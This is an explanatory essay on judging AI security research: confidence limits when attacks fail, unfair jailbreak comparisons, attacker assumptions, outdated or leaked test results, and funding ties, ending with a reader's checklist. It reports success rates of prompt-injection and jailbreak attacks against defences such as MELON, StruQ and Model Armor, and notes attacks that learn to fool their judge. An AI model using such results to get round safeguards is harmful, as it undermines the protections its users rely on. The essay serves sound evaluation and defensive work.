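Suppose a lab attacks a model 100 times and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%.

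If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lab can rule out only those values of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

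If a lab makes 100 attempts to break a system and all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3% (2.95% exactly). If the true rate were 3%, a second attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

The attempts also have to be independent. A lab that tries ten goals ten times each has made 100 attempts, but if the model treats each goal the same way every time, it has really made ten, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. (The exact formula is better than 3/n for such small samples.)

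The original SecAlign stopped every attack in AgentDojo. If that test used the 629 original cases, the rule of three puts the true attack success rate below 0.5%, but only for attacks like AgentDojo's. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks changed.

Small studies can still be worth doing, because one confirmed successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Realistic tasks such as CVE-Bench's also take a long time to build, which limits how many a study can include. A small sample is a problem mainly when a lab uses it to conclude that a system is safe, or that one system is safer than another.

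A bigger sample does not make an unfair comparison fair. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue that jailbreak studies often compare attacks unfairly, for example by giving one attack more attempts than another. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one, which nobody would accept as evidence that the new treatment is better.

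*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares two attacks under different limits on the number of answers collected per request. An attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one answer each. When the researchers set the limit at five answers for both, which also meant giving rewriting one starting point instead of five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They ran each version only once, on 50 requests, and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

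### Are the attackers realistic?

A company whose product fails an academic test may object, sometimes fairly, that the researchers gave themselves powers no criminal has. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, their program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster who emails a manager's assistant would usually get no feedback.

Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets leak. Testing a defence under this worst-case assumption shows what it cannot guarantee. MELON, for example, relies on a hidden request that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks on it succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and 76% when they did not, so secrecy prevented only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

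The relevant test depends on the decision. A company trying to reduce ordinary phishing needs to know how many attacks a detector stops and how many legitimate messages it blocks. It needs the worst-case result if it is considering letting its assistant read the payroll. Labs can provide both kinds of results by testing the same defence against a weak attacker and a strong one, as in the MELON test.

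Academic tests can also be unrealistically narrow. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a literature review in which teams attacking AI models covered fewer stages of an attack than teams attacking ordinary computer systems. A jailbreak study typically ends when the model gives a harmful answer, but a fraudster with that answer still has to find victims and get paid.

A broader criticism came from the hacker conference DEF CON, which published its first *Hackers' Almanack* with the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative in February 2025. Nearly 500 people had tested AI models at the conference the previous summer, and even newcomers found weaknesses. But Sven Cattell, who leads its AI Village, wrote that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible". According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, he said this was because the documentation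 of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and includes inadequate evaluations. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) adds that red teaming does not account for "unknown unknowns".

Cattell's objection is strongest for open-ended events, where a tester may find odd behaviour and have no way to tell whether it breaks a rule. A lab can avoid this problem by setting its own goal. If the goal is to make an assistant send a secret forecast to a stranger, testers can recognise success without the developer's documentation. The "unknown unknowns" are harder to deal with because a test with fixed goals will miss any failure its designers did not imagine. Improvised studies such as *Agents of Chaos* can find some of these failures, but they don't give failure rates.

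The *Almanack* recommends recording AI flaws in something like the CVE catalogue, so that knowledge builds up across tests. This would help with known flaws, but a model with no recorded flaws could be either secure or untested.

### How quickly do results go out of date?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications about generative AI and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. In most cases, the developer of at least one of the models had already released a successor. The sample was small, hand-picked and not limited to security.

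Readers often cannot work out the delay. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a much larger survey of studies that test language models, found that only 18.4% of full-text papers state when the tests took place. Of the papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was switched on. That setting can matter a lot. For example, GPT-5's score on a sample of CyberGym tasks nearly tripled when it reasoned at length. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers tested particular models.

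Old results can still be correct. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* argues that a study can remain authoritative about what it measured, while a benchmark result can mislead within weeks if it leaves out how the researchers set up the model. The argument that a model's outputs reveal the size of its hidden state is still sound, even though OpenAI and Google have changed the services involved. But GPT-5's 22% score in the CyberGym team's own 2025 tests does not show what systems can do in late 2026.

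Tests often cannot be repeated because companies update or retire their models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models for this reason, and because accounts used to send them harmful requests were often suspended. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), a survey of 5,242 medical papers, treats open-weight models as having no retirement date, since anyone with a copy can keep running it. But a lab that tests only open models learns less about the products most people use. Testing one open and one commercial model gives one result that others can repeat and another about a current product.

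Published tests can also leak into the data that later models learn from. A model that has seen the answers to a hacking test looks more capable than it is, and a model whose developer has trained it on published jailbreaks looks safer than it is. Souly, Lu and colleagues found that the nonsense suffixes of 2023 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against them. However, the newer models may simply be better at refusing.

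A lab can test for leakage by writing new attacks of the same type and difficulty and keeping them private. If the new attacks succeed much more often than the published ones, the model has probably learned to resist the published attacks specifically.

### Ties between universities and companies

Researchers who study AI companies often depend on them for access, computing credits or future jobs. *The Attacker Moves Second* has co-authors with close ties to these companies. Milad Nasr was at Google DeepMind in 2023 when he noticed that ChatGPT was leaking training data, and by 2025 he worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Nicholas Carlini had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Chawin Sitawarin, who also co-authored Berkeley's StruQ defence, had joined Google DeepMind.

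These ties did not stop the team from publishing embarrassing results. Its attacks broke StruQ in every case and succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, a detector that Google sells. But five of the authors had also helped to create CaMeL, which was not among the 12 defences tested. There may be a good technical reason for leaving it out, and nothing suggests that the authors were protecting it. Still, attacks by people who did not build CaMeL would be better evidence of how well it works.

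A company can influence research by choosing which projects to help. The ExploitGym team, for example, needed a developer's help to test a restricted model. A lab in that position has a reason to stay on good terms if it hopes to test the developer's next model. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that any lab has softened its findings.

Universities and companies still have a strong case for working together. The study of poisoned training data had to train 72 models from scratch, which few universities could afford. When Carlini's team worked out the size of the hidden layers in OpenAI's models, only OpenAI could confirm the figures. Company researchers also know which weaknesses matter in practice and can get them fixed.

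Researchers who are independent of companies still have an incentive to exaggerate, because they get more attention for an attack that works than for one that fails. The claims of near-perfect jailbreaks that the Berkeley team criticised made commercial models look weaker than they were, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

At a minimum, a paper should disclose who paid for the work, who supplied models or credits, who employed each author at the time, and whether any company could delay or edit the text. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, for instance, discloses its European Union grant and states that the views are the authors' own. If results will decide a law or a major purchase, it is worth waiting for a team without the same ties to repeat the test.

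### A checklist for reading a security study

- **Success:** What did the attacker have to achieve? Is the rate a share of attempts, or of goals that the attacker reached at least once?
- **Judge:** Did people check a sample of this study's answers, and does the paper give the judge's error rates? Did the same judge also steer the attack? If so, the attack may have learned to fool the judge.
- **Baseline:** How often did the plain request work when the researchers asked it as many times as they tried the attack?
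- **Strength:** If the paper proposes a defence, did somebody who knew its design make a serious effort to break it?
- **Sample:** How many separate goals did the researchers test, and how wide is the confidence interval? If nothing succeeded, divide three by the number of independent attempts.
- **Attacker:** What could the attacker see, know and do? Would an attacker on the system you care about have the same powers?
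- **Model:** Which version did the researchers test, on what date, with which settings and safeguards? Can you still get it?
- **Leakage:** Were the test items public before the developer trained the model?
- **Scope:** Does the conclusion concern the models tested, or "AI" in general?
- **Interests:** Who paid, who gave access, who employs the authors, and who could have stopped publication?
- **Repetition:** Has an unconnected team got a similar result?

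Few papers will satisfy every point, and some gaps matter more than others. A missing confidence interval matters a great deal if the paper claims that a product is safe, but hardly at all if it reports one working attack that the developer has confirmed.
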